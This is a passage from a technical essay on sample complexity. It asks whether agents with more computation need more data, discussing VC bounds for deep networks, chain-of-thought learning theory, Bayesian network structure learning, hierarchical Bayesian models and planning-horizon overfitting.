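Depth also allows a closer fit, and again this depends on the type of unit. In *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) prove limits on how closely a network can approximate the functions in a given set. For ReLU networks the limit depends on the product LW, but for piecewise-constant units it depends only on W. For functions of two features whose values change at a limited rate, the worst-case error of a ReLU network can't fall faster than 1/√(LW), ignoring logarithmic factors, so a network with four times as many layers and the same W might halve its error. Earlier work cited in the paper reached this rate with bit extraction. In these constructions, the same digits lower the approximation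 error and raise the VC dimension.

### The ceiling set by free bits

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits. If each of W weights takes up b bits, there are 2^(bW) ways to set them, so a network with a fixed layout can compute at most 2^(bW) different functions, and its VC dimension is at most bW. For a network with 1,000 eight-bit weights, that limit is 8,000, regardless of depth. If some setting of those weights makes no errors, the finite-class formula gives 55,482 examples as sufficient for at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, again at any depth. With 10,000 eight-bit weights, the bound on the VC dimension is 80,000, which is less than the figure for even the shallowest network in the table above.

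Goldberg and Jerrum mention this ceiling but call it unenlightening, because it depends on how a computer represents numbers and not on the rules themselves. They wanted a bound that holds for any representation. For a bounded agent, though, memory is part of the computation budget, and the ceiling is often the more useful bound. With 64-bit parameters, it is 64k. Goldberg and Jerrum's running-time bound is lower only for programs of at most 13 steps, and a program with 14 or more parameters needs more than 13 steps just to read them.

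The same reasoning applies to programs. As with AIXItl, a limit of ℓ bits allows fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs, so their VC dimension is at most ℓ. If one of the programs makes no errors, 6,969 examples are enough for programs of up to 1,000 bits at the same accuracy and confidence, however long the programs may run.

The number of free bits, meaning the bits that learning can change, thus limits the worst-case need for data. Running time affects how much of that capacity the rules can use. Adding memory and filling it with new parameters raises the limit. If an agent gains only time, its worst-case need for data may rise for a while, as slower rules become available, but it can't exceed the limit. The anonymous comment treated growth in memory and growth in time alike.

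A ceiling can be too high to be useful in practice. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a ceiling of 16 billion, and few tasks come with that many labelled examples. Anthony and Bartlett point out that people often train networks on a tenth as many examples as parameters, and that many of these networks still seem to avoid overfitting. They suggest one possible explanation is that the bounds describe the worst case. They also develop bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. These bounds are relevant to bit extraction because the ramps in Bartlett and colleagues' construction have a slope of 2^(m+2), which is more than four trillion for 40-digit numbers.

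### One rule applied many times

Another way to compute for longer is to apply the same rule repeatedly. A language model does this when it generates text. It picks the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and runs the same network on the result. The intermediate text before an answer is often called a chain of thought.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this process in the PAC framework. The learner has a class of rules, each of which maps any text to a next token. One unknown rule in the class gives the correct answer to every prompt by generating T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner has to predict the answers to new prompts.

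When a learner reuses one rule at every step, choosing that rule determines all T steps, so a class of |H| rules gives at most |H| different ways to get from prompts to answers, however large T is. If each step may use a different rule, there can be up to |H|^T. For a class of 1,024 rules and a calculation of 100 steps, with the same accuracy and confidence as before, 100 examples are enough to learn a single reused rule. If every step has its own rule, there are 2^1000 possible sequences of rules, and the formula gives 6,962 examples. Joshi and colleagues note that without reuse, sample complexity must in general grow linearly with T.

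Longer computations can need more data when the class of rules is infinite, or so large that counting the rules gives a poor bound. Joshi and colleagues show that if the class has VC dimension d for a single step, the VC dimension for final answers after T steps is at most of order dT. They also prove that for some classes the factor T is unavoidable, even though every step uses the same rule. For any d and T, there is a class of VC dimension d and a distribution of prompts for which fewer than dT/2 examples are not enough. Whatever method the learner uses, some rule in the class gives it an error of at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8.

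For example, each rule could have its own secret string of 100 binary digits, and each prompt could be a number from 1 to 100. The rule writes out its string, one digit per step. At step 101, it answers by copying the digit at the position given by the prompt. If the text so far doesn't match the start of its string, the rule writes 0.

For a single step, this class has a VC dimension of only one. A rule writes a 1 only if the text so far matches the start of its string and the string's next digit is 1. Labeling two different partial strings in every possible way would require a rule that writes 1 after both, so one would have to be the beginning of the other. The longer one then already contains the digit that follows the shorter one, so every rule that writes 1 after the longer one writes that digit after the shorter one. This makes one of the four combinations of labels impossible.

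Over 101 steps, the VC dimension is 100, because the secret string can give the 100 prompts any combination of answers. A learner that sees only final answers gets one digit per example. Once it has seen 50 different prompts, it can only guess the answers to the other 50.

Lengthening the calculation adds no rules to the class here. It has 2^100 members at every length, so the finite-class bound of 724 examples always applies. The whole calculation can reveal all of the difference between two rules, while a single step reveals very little of it. This is much like bit extraction, with the secret string in place of a weight.

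Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that the VC dimension for final answers can grow with T at many different rates. For any rate r(T) that never decreases and for which r(T₁ + T₂) is at most r(T₁) + r(T₂), they construct a class whose VC dimension for final answers lies between r(T) and 2r(T) at every length T. The rate may be constant, logarithmic, square-root or linear. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the VC dimension by about ten at a square-root rate and by about a hundred at a linear rate.

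Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure like the VC dimension can both identify all the classes whose data needs grow slower than linearly with the length of the calculation and bound that growth. So the number of steps and the VC dimension of one step don't determine how much more data a longer calculation needs. The increase can be zero or proportional to the length.

### When the learner sees the steps

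In the secret-string example, a learner that sees the whole calculation needs only one example, because the rule writes out all 100 digits before its answer. Joshi and colleagues show that seeing the steps helps much more generally. When the steps are visible, each example contains T small examples, one for every token. The learner can pick any rule that reproduces all of them, and the number of full examples it needs grows at most in proportion to d·log T.

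Hanneke and colleagues remove the remaining dependence on the number of steps, T, from the upper bound on how many examples are needed to learn from visible steps. They prove this for every class of finite VC dimension. However, their bound also depends on the class's dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than d.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, get rid of that factor with a simple method. Bagging trains several predictors on random resamples of the same data and lets them vote. In this case each predictor must reproduce every step in its resample, and the group chooses each new token by majority. For binary tokens, the number of examples needed is of order

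(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

at any length T. This is the best possible order, since learning even a single step can require that many. The guarantee also covers every token of the calculation, so the learner can't count a correct answer as a success if it made a mistake on the way.

The vote works because different predictors can fail at different steps. At each step of most new calculations, most of the predictors choose the right token, even if no single predictor is right at every step. The number of predictors needed grows slowly with the length of the calculation. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 16 predictors for a thousand steps and 26 for a million. Altabaa and colleagues cite a theorem by Li that a single predictor can need more data as T grows, even if it reproduces all the training steps. Whether a longer calculation needs more examples therefore depends partly on the learning method.

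These results count an example with a thousand visible steps as one example. Someone who has to write out the steps would probably count it as more, and the total number of tokens still grows with T. The theorems also assume that all the steps come from one perfect rule in the class, but human demonstrations contain mistakes and shortcuts, and different people solve the same problem in different ways. The results also depend on the class having finite VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues describe a class with infinite VC dimension that needs no examples if T is even but that no learner can learn if T is odd, even when it sees the steps.

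### Policies with more computation and the same parameters

In *On the Role of Iterative Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) test what happens when a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards how to act in each situation, gains computation but no parameters. They argue that more computation doesn't have to mean a larger hypothesis class with weaker generalization, and that it can even improve generalization.

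They prove two theorems about policies that are programs of limited length. The first is that if one time limit is sufficiently longer than another, there is a task on which the best policy under the longer limit does arbitrarily better than any policy under the shorter one. In the proof, each situation contains the text of a program, and the right action is the opposite of what that program would do there. A policy under the longer limit has time to simulate the program and do the opposite. Any policy under the shorter limit will sometimes be given its own text, and whatever action it takes there is wrong by construction.

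Ghugare and colleagues' second theorem is about generalization. They construct a task in which a fast policy can be perfect in training, for instance by storing the right action for each of finitely many situations. The fast policy fails on infinitely many longer tasks, while a slower policy with the right algorithm succeeds on them.

These theorems establish what the best policies can do, but not how many examples a learner needs to find them. A longer time limit still permits the fast policy that memorized the training tasks. That policy and the one that generalizes both have perfect training scores, so a learner can't choose between them using the training data alone. Although the theorem rules out good generalization when there is too little time, it doesn't guarantee that a learner with more time will generalize well.

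To test what learners find in practice, Ghugare and colleagues built a small network that can apply one block once or many times with the same weights. At each pass, the block mixes its previous state with newly computed values, in proportions set by a learned gate. More passes take more computation but add no parameters, so the ceiling from the number of free bits stays the same.

They tested it on 31 tasks. Twenty-five come from OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset. Four are versions of Boxpick, in which an agent moves boxes to target squares on a grid, and two are versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. In the Boxpick and Lights Out tasks, the agents trained on short problems and were tested on longer ones. In some Boxpick tasks, for example, they trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters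 of the grid and were tested on moving them between diagonally opposite quarters.

Ghugare and colleagues compared five passes through the block with two other designs. One is a plain feedforward network with about as many parameters but less computation. The other is a residual network, a deep network in which each layer has its own weights. In Boxpick it had 3 million parameters, against 500,000 for the repeated block. The average success rates at the end of training, in percent, were:

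| Task | Repeated block, five passes | Residual network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| boxpick-exact-3 | 95.5 | 93.8 | 67.0 |
| boxpick-exact-4 | 97.4 | 58 | 37 |
| boxpick-gen-4-1 | 93.3 | 57.7 | 73.2 |
| boxpick-gen-4-2 | 87.4 | 32.8 | 64.3 |
| lightsout-3x3 | 100 | 66 | 1.5 |
| lightsout-4x5 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Halfway through training, the repeated block already had a higher success rate on five of these six tasks than either alternative had at the end. It did better on those tasks with half as much experience, the opposite of what the anonymous comment would predict.

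The comparison with the residual network resembles the choice between reusing one rule and learning a new one for each step. Ghugare and colleagues suspect that the residual network overfitted the tasks it had seen, and they point to its more variable results across training runs, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Reusing weights also wasn't enough by itself, because extra passes didn't bring the same benefits when they repeated a residual block instead of their own. The gates therefore seem to matter too.

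More passes didn't always help. On OGBench, where the data were fixed, extra passes considerably improved success in the manipulation and puzzle tasks but made little difference in the navigation tasks. Going from one pass to ten improved performance up to eightfold on some hard tasks, but in Boxpick performance often peaked at five passes. Ghugare and colleagues used the same number of passes in every situation, and they didn't test transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

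An agent that computes more might also do better because it explores better and so collects better data. To separate the two effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on the data that an active agent had collected in two of the Boxpick tasks. The largest improvement came when the passive agent used five passes and the active agent used only one. The active agent performed poorly, but its data contained almost everything the passive agent needed.

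When the roles were reversed, a passive agent with one pass did worse than an ordinary one-pass agent, even though its data came from an agent with five passes. Ghugare and colleagues say this could be because learning from another agent's data is difficult in itself, or because one pass is too little computation to learn a good policy even from good data. The experiment shows that extra computation improved what an agent learned from the same data on these two tasks, but it doesn't measure sample complexity because the size of the dataset didn't vary.

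## Do denser connections within a model need more data?

The anonymous commenter also expected an agent with more computation to adopt more connected theories, but didn't say what the connections join. In a neural network, an extra connection is an extra weight, so the bounds on the number of weights already apply. Two other readings make the claim precise, though the commenter may have meant neither. Connectedness could mean the number of direct causes each variable has in the agent's model, and extra causes can multiply the data needed. It could also mean links between levels of theory, which let an agent use its general beliefs when learning about a new case and often reduce the data needed.

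### Direct causes in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network represents how several variables depend on one another. An arrow points to each variable from each of its parents, the variables that influence it directly, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If ripeness is the only parent of softness, the table for softness needs two numbers, such as a 0.9 probability that a ripe papaya is soft and a 0.2 probability that an unripe one is. If bruising also softens papayas, the table needs four numbers, and each further yes-or-no parent doubles that count.

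A network of n yes-or-no variables with k parents each therefore has about n·2^k numbers in its tables. With 20 variables, that is 40 numbers for one parent, 640 for five and 20,480 for ten. The exact maximums are lower (39, 511 and 11,263) because the arrows can't form loops, so some variables must have fewer parents. If each variable may depend on all the variables before it, the tables hold 1,048,575 numbers, and the network can represent any distribution over the 20 variables.

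The need for data grows in the same way. Canonne, Kane and colleagues (2016) prove in *Testing Bayesian Networks* that learning a network of n variables, each with at most k parents, takes on the order of 2^k·n/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the largest error allowed in the probability of any event, and the learner must succeed with 90% confidence. Going from one parent to five multiplies this number by 16, and going from one to ten multiplies it by 512.

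In the worst case, a learner can't avoid this growth. Canonne and colleagues consider a network whose first k variables are fair coin flips and the parents of all the others. Each of the 2^k possible outcomes selects a separate distribution for the remaining variables. With ten coins there are 1,024 distributions, and the learner can't use examples from one to learn another. To be accurate overall, it must learn at least half of them, and each takes on the order of n/ε² examples.

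### Finding the best network

An agent usually has to learn the arrows as well as the numbers, and the time this takes depends heavily on how many parents it allows each variable. With at most one parent per variable, the network is a tree, and in 1968 Chow and Liu published a fast way to find the best one. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues, 2020) describes their method, which first estimates the mutual information of each pair of variables, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It then finds the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. It can do this by adding the strongest links one at a time and skipping any that would close a loop. Twenty variables can form about 2.6 × 10^23 trees, but the learner only has to estimate mutual information for 190 pairs.

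The search becomes much harder with more parents. Chickering proved in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* that, under a common Bayesian score, finding a network that scores above a given threshold is NP-complete when each variable may have at most K parents. No known method solves every instance of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. According to *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012), the search is already hard with a limit of two parents.

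Chickering and colleagues show that plenty of data does not, in general, make the search easier. Chickering's earlier proof had left that possibility open because it uses a dataset with a single record and a complicated prior. With a limit of three or more parents, finding the simplest network that fits is NP-hard even for a learner with direct access to the true distribution. Such a learner has nothing left to learn from data, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

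There are exceptions. In *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning*, Ganian and Korchemna (2026) study the graph of links that a learner is willing to consider. If removing a few links would leave that graph without loops, the learner can find the best network in a reasonable time, however many variables there are. *Learning Factor Graphs in Polynomial Time & Sample Complexity* (2012) gives a fast algorithm for networks in which each variable has a limited number of parents and children. The algorithm's goal is a distribution close to the true one, which can be easier to find than the best network.

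Exact search takes a lot of computation even for fairly simple networks such as polytrees. A polytree has no loops, even ignoring the direction of its arrows, but a variable may have several parents. In *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning*, Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2026) reduced the time for finding the best polytree on n variables from about 3^n steps to just over 2^n, if the limit on parents is fixed. They also show that no algorithm can be much faster if a standard conjecture holds. At 2^n steps, each extra variable doubles the computation, so 20 variables take about a million steps and 40 take about a trillion, ignoring smaller factors.

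A small budget may limit an agent to trees, or to shortcuts that can miss the best network. A larger budget lets it search networks with several parents per variable, which have bigger tables to fill from the same data. This is the clearest case so far of the mechanism the anonymous commenter had in mind. The agent can still choose a tree, but if we judge it against the best network with five parents per variable, it may need 16 times as many examples as the bound gives for one parent.

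Choosing a tree can take a lot of data, though. If the true distribution is a tree, Chow and Liu's method needs on the order of n/ε examples to find a nearly optimal tree, but otherwise it may need n²/ε². (Here ε limits the extra Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.) With 20 variables and ε = 0.1, these figures are 200 and 40,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give an example with three variables in which each pair agrees about three quarters of the time. A tree can include only two of the three links, and the learner needs a lot of data to determine which link is weakest. With a network that allowed all three links, the learner wouldn't have to make this choice.

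### Fit alone favours dense networks

An agent with enough computation to search dense networks may adopt one only because it fits chance patterns in the sample. Friedman and Yakhini (2013) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks* that a learner who compares networks only by how probable they make the data will never prefer to leave out a link. Adding a parent can't increase the remaining uncertainty about a variable in the sample, and chance alone nearly always makes that uncertainty a little smaller. The completely connected network therefore always fits at least as well as any other, although it usually overfits.

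The standard correction is a penalty for each number in the tables. One version treats the network as part of a message. The sender describes the network, then uses it to describe the data, and tries to keep the whole message short. With N examples, each number takes about ½·log₂N bits to describe, because the sample doesn't determine it more precisely than that.

Suppose softness already has four parents and the learner considers adding a fifth, which would expand the table from 16 numbers to 32. With 200 examples, the penalty for the 16 additional numbers is about 61 bits, so the new parent has to save at least 0.31 bits per papaya. That is a lot, since a yes-or-no variable has at most one bit of uncertainty. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is 106 bits, and a saving of 0.011 bits per papaya is enough. A learner with this penalty can search dense networks and still choose a sparse one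 until it has enough data to justify more links.

### Cheap links and expensive tables

The links themselves need little data. Naming one parent out of n variables takes log₂n bits, so listing k parents takes at most k·log₂n bits per variable. For 20 variables and 10,000 examples, with the same cost per number as before, the description of a network divides up as follows:

| Parents per variable | Numbers in the tables | Bits for the tables | Bits for the links |
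|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 259 | 86 |
| 5 | 511 | 3,395 | 432 |
| 10 | 11,263 | 74,830 | 864 |

Canonne and colleagues' bound shows the same pattern. If the learner doesn't know the links, it can fit one network for each possible arrangement and then choose among them with a tournament. The tournament is impractically slow because there are so many arrangements, but it adds only about k·n·log n/ε² examples to the 2^k·n/ε² needed for the tables. The added term grows linearly with k rather than exponentially.

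*Information-theoretic limits of Bayesian network structure learning* (2016) gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed to recover the links between n variables. If the maximum number of parents per variable, k, is small and the probabilities in the tables aren't too extreme, the bound grows in proportion to k·log n. For a fixed k, going from 20 variables to 400 only doubles the bound. If the number of parents is unlimited, the bound grows in proportion to n.

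The exponential growth comes from full tables, in which every combination of parents has its own unrelated probability. Many causes combine more simply. In a "noisy-OR" table, each cause that is present has its own chance of failing to produce the effect, independently of the others. Suppose a bruise fails to spoil a papaya with probability 0.4 and a hot day fails with probability 0.5. A papaya with both then stays good with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Ten causes need ten numbers instead of 1,024, so a network of 20 variables with up to ten parents each needs at most 200 numbers.

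Variables can also share a table. If the 20 variables record whether each of 20 similar trees is diseased, and the same five kinds of neighbour affect each tree, one table of 32 numbers may serve for all of them. This saves data in the same way as reusing one rule at every step of a long calculation. But both shortcuts can raise the approximation error. A noisy-OR table can't represent two causes that cancel each other out, and a shared table is wrong if some trees resist the disease.

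On this reading, the commenter is right about models with full tables but largely wrong about the links. A densely connected model needs exponentially more data only if the agent lets every combination of causes have its own effect. Canonne and colleagues note that in many applications the maximum number of parents per variable is one or another small constant.

### Links between levels of theory

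A hierarchical Bayesian model represents beliefs at several levels. The lower level describes each case, and the upper level describes what such cases are usually like. The main example in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's stack of bags of coloured marbles.

A simplified version shows how the upper level reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose a learner considers two theories of the stack equally likely. In the uniform theory, all the marbles in a bag have the same colour, and half the bags are black and half white. In the mixed theory, every bag is half black and half white. The learner draws two marbles from each of five large bags, and each pair matches in colour. Five matching pairs are certain under the uniform theory and have a probability of 1/32 under the mixed theory, so the odds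 become 32 to 1 in favour of the uniform theory.

The learner then draws one black marble from a sixth bag. The next marble from that bag is certain to be black under the uniform theory and has an even chance of being black under the mixed theory. Weighting the two theories by their odds gives a probability of (32 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/33, or about 98%, that it is black. Without the first five bags, the probability would have been 75%. To reach 98% from the sixth bag alone, the learner would have to draw six black marbles in a row instead of one.

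Kemp and colleagues use a more flexible model, which allows any degree of mixing within bags and any average colour across the stack. Given 20 marbles from each of 20 uniform bags, the model needs only one black marble from a new bag to estimate that 99% of that bag is black. A version that can't learn at the upper level estimates 75%, however many other bags it has data from.

Children seem to learn in a similar way. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning invented names for four kinds of object. They saw two examples of each kind, which had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. Afterwards, the children saw one object of a new kind and had to choose which of three others belonged with it. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, against 33%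 for random guessing. Children of that age don't normally do this. The children in the experiment also learned more names for ordinary objects than before, apparently because one example of each was now more informative.

The model doesn't explain why the children failed to apply what they had learned to new kinds when the experimenters showed them the same objects without naming them. It predicts that children will make this generalization if they understand which objects belong together.

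### The blessing of abstraction

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum found in *Learning a Theory of Causality* (2010) that a learner can often learn the upper level before working out most of the individual cases. They call this the "blessing of abstraction", in contrast to the "curse of dimensionality", where the number of hypotheses grows exponentially as a problem gains dimensions.

A simulated ideal learner observed 50 causal systems with four variables each. Each system had 543 possible arrangements of causes. The learner started with no preference among 691 possible theories of what causal systems are like in general. In the correct theory, some variables are interventions, which nothing else in the system influences and which directly affect only one other variable.

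In most runs, the learner identified the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system. By about 60 observations per system, it was learning the individual systems as well as a learner that knew the correct theory from the start. It did better at every stage than a learner with no theory, even though it had more to learn. Goodman and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the evidence, since every observation of any system bears on the general theory.

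The upper level adds theories but no new arrangements of causes. It changes which arrangements the learner expects, so the learner needs fewer observations to choose among them. Counting hypotheses alone would miss this benefit. Background knowledge seems to matter for people too. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) report that without it, people who see only correlations often learn little from them, even with a lot of data.

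The simulation used a lot of computation for such small systems because the learner considered every theory and every arrangement. With five variables instead of four, there would be 29,281 arrangements per system. An agent may therefore need a larger computation budget to use an upper level, and here the larger budget would reduce the amount of data it needs. The simulation also favoured the learner because the true theory was always among the 691 theories it considered.

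### Baxter's bound for related tasks

Jonathan Baxter proved a similar result without assuming an ideal Bayesian learner. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), he considers a learner that faces q related tasks and looks for one set of features that works for all of them. For example, the tasks might be to recognize q different people, using the same facial features each time. The number of examples needed for each task is of order

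F + W/q

where F is the number of features and W measures the complexity of the class from which the learner picks them. The tasks share the cost of finding the features, but each has to pay separately for learning how to use them. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) gives a more general bound of the same form, a + b/q.

Suppose there are 10 features and W is 10,000. Ignoring constants, a learner with one task needs about 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 110 for each, or 11,000 in total, compared with about a million if it learned every task separately. Baxter also proves that on the order of W tasks are enough to find features that work well on new tasks of the same kind. A learner with only one task saves no examples, because all the data for finding the features must come from that task.

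### When pooling fails

How much a model gains from pooling depends on the kind of evidence it gets. Kemp and colleagues divided 64 draws evenly among different numbers of uniform bags. With one draw from each of 64 bags, their model learned nothing about whether bags are uniform, because a single marble can't show whether the others match it. With 32 draws from each of two bags, it could infer with fair confidence that those two were uniform, but not that bags in general were. It learned most about bags in general from two draws from each of 32 bags. Goodman and colleagues likewise found that learning was very slow with only five causal systems, or when no observable feature helped to identify the interventions.

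Sometimes the cases differ too much for one to reveal much about another. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 mixed bags, each with 10% to 40% black marbles. The model correctly learned that bags are mixed and that about a quarter of all marbles are black. After one black marble from a new bag, it still predicted that most of the bag was white, and it needed many more draws to change that prediction. The upper level improved the model's first guess about a new bag, but it would have made a mostly black bag slower to recognize.

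Pooling does harm when the learner treats unrelated cases as related. Suppose the learner with the five matching pairs draws its sixth bag from a different stack, where every bag is half black and half white. After one black marble, it gives the next a 98% chance of being black, when the true chance is 50%. Without the first five bags, its estimate would have been 75%, which is closer. Baxter warns that grouping too many tasks together can clearly do harm, and he cites experiments by Rich Caruana in which this happened. He adds that it isn't always clear whether a task belongs with the others.

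A learner can try to work out the grouping from the data. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to sort categories into kinds and learn separate expectations for each kind. They gave it two examples from each of four categories, of which two were solid objects and two were substances. The model found the two kinds without being given their number, then matched new solid objects by shape and new substances by material. This takes more computation than assuming that all the categories are alike, because the model has to evaluate different ways of dividing up the categories as well as different theories of each kind.

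## Does planning further ahead need more data?

The fourth respect the anonymous commenter listed was how far ahead an agent's models reach. Looking further ahead takes more computation, so an agent with a larger budget might well do so. If the agent has learned its model of the world from limited data, planning further ahead can make its choices worse, and the best planning horizon depends on how much data it has. The harm occurs largely when a planner treats its estimated model as true.

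### Markov decision processes and the discount factor

Planning theory usually describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns one action to each state. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| policies, so a task with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024.

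The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as a reward now. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with γ = 0.99 and 35% with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A common measure of the planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors. The task fixes the evaluation discount factor, which is used to score policies, and the agent chooses the planning discount factor. The agent estimates a model from data, computes the best policy for that model, and follows that policy in the real task. This is called certainty equivalence.

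The planning loss is how much less value the agent gets than the best policy for the true task would, measured from the starting state where this gap is largest. The agent is compared with that same policy whatever horizon it plans with, as in Soares's version of the question.

### How the horizon enlarges the set of policies

Suppose the agent knows the rewards but has to learn the transition probabilities. Jiang and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. When the planning discount factor is 0, there is only one, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). No policy drops out of the set as the discount factor rises. When the discount factor is close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, unless every state offers the same highest reward. With 10 states and 2 actions,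 that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

The set never loses a member because making the agent move less often can offset a higher γ. Suppose a policy is optimal for some transition probabilities when γ = 0.5. We can change those probabilities so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. With γ = 0.9, every policy is then worth exactly five times as much as it was under the original probabilities with γ = 0.5. The ranking of policies is unchanged, so the same policy is still optimal.

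The figure of 256 comes from a world with two traps, which are states the agent can never leave. One trap gives a reward of 1 per step, the highest anywhere, and the other gives at most 0.9. For any policy over the remaining eight states, the world can be set up so that the action the policy chooses leads to the better trap and the other action leads to the worse one. With γ = 0.99, reaching the better trap is worth an extra 9.9, which outweighs any difference in immediate reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The chosen policy is therefore optimal, and there are 2^8 ways to choose it. With γ = 0.5, the better trap is worth only an extra 0.1, which differences in immediate reward can easily outweigh.

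This result fits the commenter's claim well, since looking further ahead enlarges the set of policies from which the agent must select using its data. But it depends on the rewards being fixed, because if they could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. For unknown rewards, Jiang and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of functions can match random noise on the sample. This complexity rose with the planning discount factor in their 10,000 random MDPs, but they don't prove that it always does.

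### The bound on planning loss

Let h be the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), and let H be the same quantity for the evaluation discount factor. Rewards lie between 0 and R, the agent has n observations of each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at its planning horizon. Rewritten in terms of horizons, Jiang and colleagues' theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

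R(H − h) + 2R·h²·sqrt(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n))

The term R(H − h) is the loss from planning over a horizon h that is shorter than the true horizon H. It falls by R for each step added to h and reaches zero when h equals H.

The other term is the loss caused by model error. Its square root comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to every combination of state, action and policy, much as in the earlier bound for hypothesis classes. The term has one factor of h because a longer horizon allows a larger total reward, and another because errors accumulate from step to step. The factor of 2 again allows for misjudging both the chosen policy and the best one. An agent that uses an imperfect judge to pick the best of many sampled answers faces a similar risk of overrating its choice.

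To put numbers into the bound, we need a value for |Π|. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated it by generating random transition probabilities for tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. The number of optimal policies they found rose gradually, from 1 at a discount factor of 0 to about 20 at 0.99. With their estimates, R = 1, an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the loss is:

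| Planning discount factor | Horizon | 20 observations | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 101.7 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187.6 | 94.4 | 90.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9,829 | 440 | 44.0 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, because earning the highest reward at every step would total only 100. With 20 observations of each action in each state, the best guarantee in the table is a loss of at most 99.8. With five observations, even the guarantee at a discount factor of 0 is above 100. The bound gives a reason to expect a tradeoff, but it gives almost no information about the size of the loss when data are scarce. An upper bound also can't show that a long horizon does harm.

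Arumugam and colleagues write that the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0 when there are fewer than 50,000 samples. The formula doesn't seem to support this, since with 10,000 samples the bound is already lower at 0.9 than at 0. They also find that above 900,000 samples the bound is lowest at the true discount factor, which roughly agrees with the formula.

The larger choice of policies adds little to the bound on the loss from model error. Allowing all 1,024 policies instead of one raises that loss by 43%, while extending the horizon from one step to 100 multiplies it by 10,000 through the factor h². The commenter is right that the policy class grows, but most of the predicted loss comes from accumulating errors and the larger rewards at stake.

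### Experiments on random tasks

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. For each MDP, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, with 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories. Each trajectory had ten random actions, so the smallest datasets averaged 2.5 observations of each action in each state, and the largest averaged 25.

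The agent estimated both rewards and transitions from a dataset and then planned exactly. On average, the best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. Planning with the true horizon of 100 steps gave a higher loss. The best discount factor also tended to rise with more data in almost every individual MDP.

In a related experiment with known rewards, a longer horizon always improved the policy's score in the estimated model, but its score in the true task improved at first and then got worse, the usual pattern of overfitting. However, the damage was much smaller than the bound allows. Average losses in these experiments were only a few points out of a possible 100.

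Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner called UCT with an accurate simulator but limited time. UCT samples possible futures from the current state and tries promising actions more often. They used it on RockSample, in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures per decision, an intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

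The samples in this test came from computation rather than from experience in the real task. Using more computation only to plan deeper could therefore lower the reward, but deeper planning was worthwhile when the extra computation also generated more samples.

### Other ways to restrict a planner

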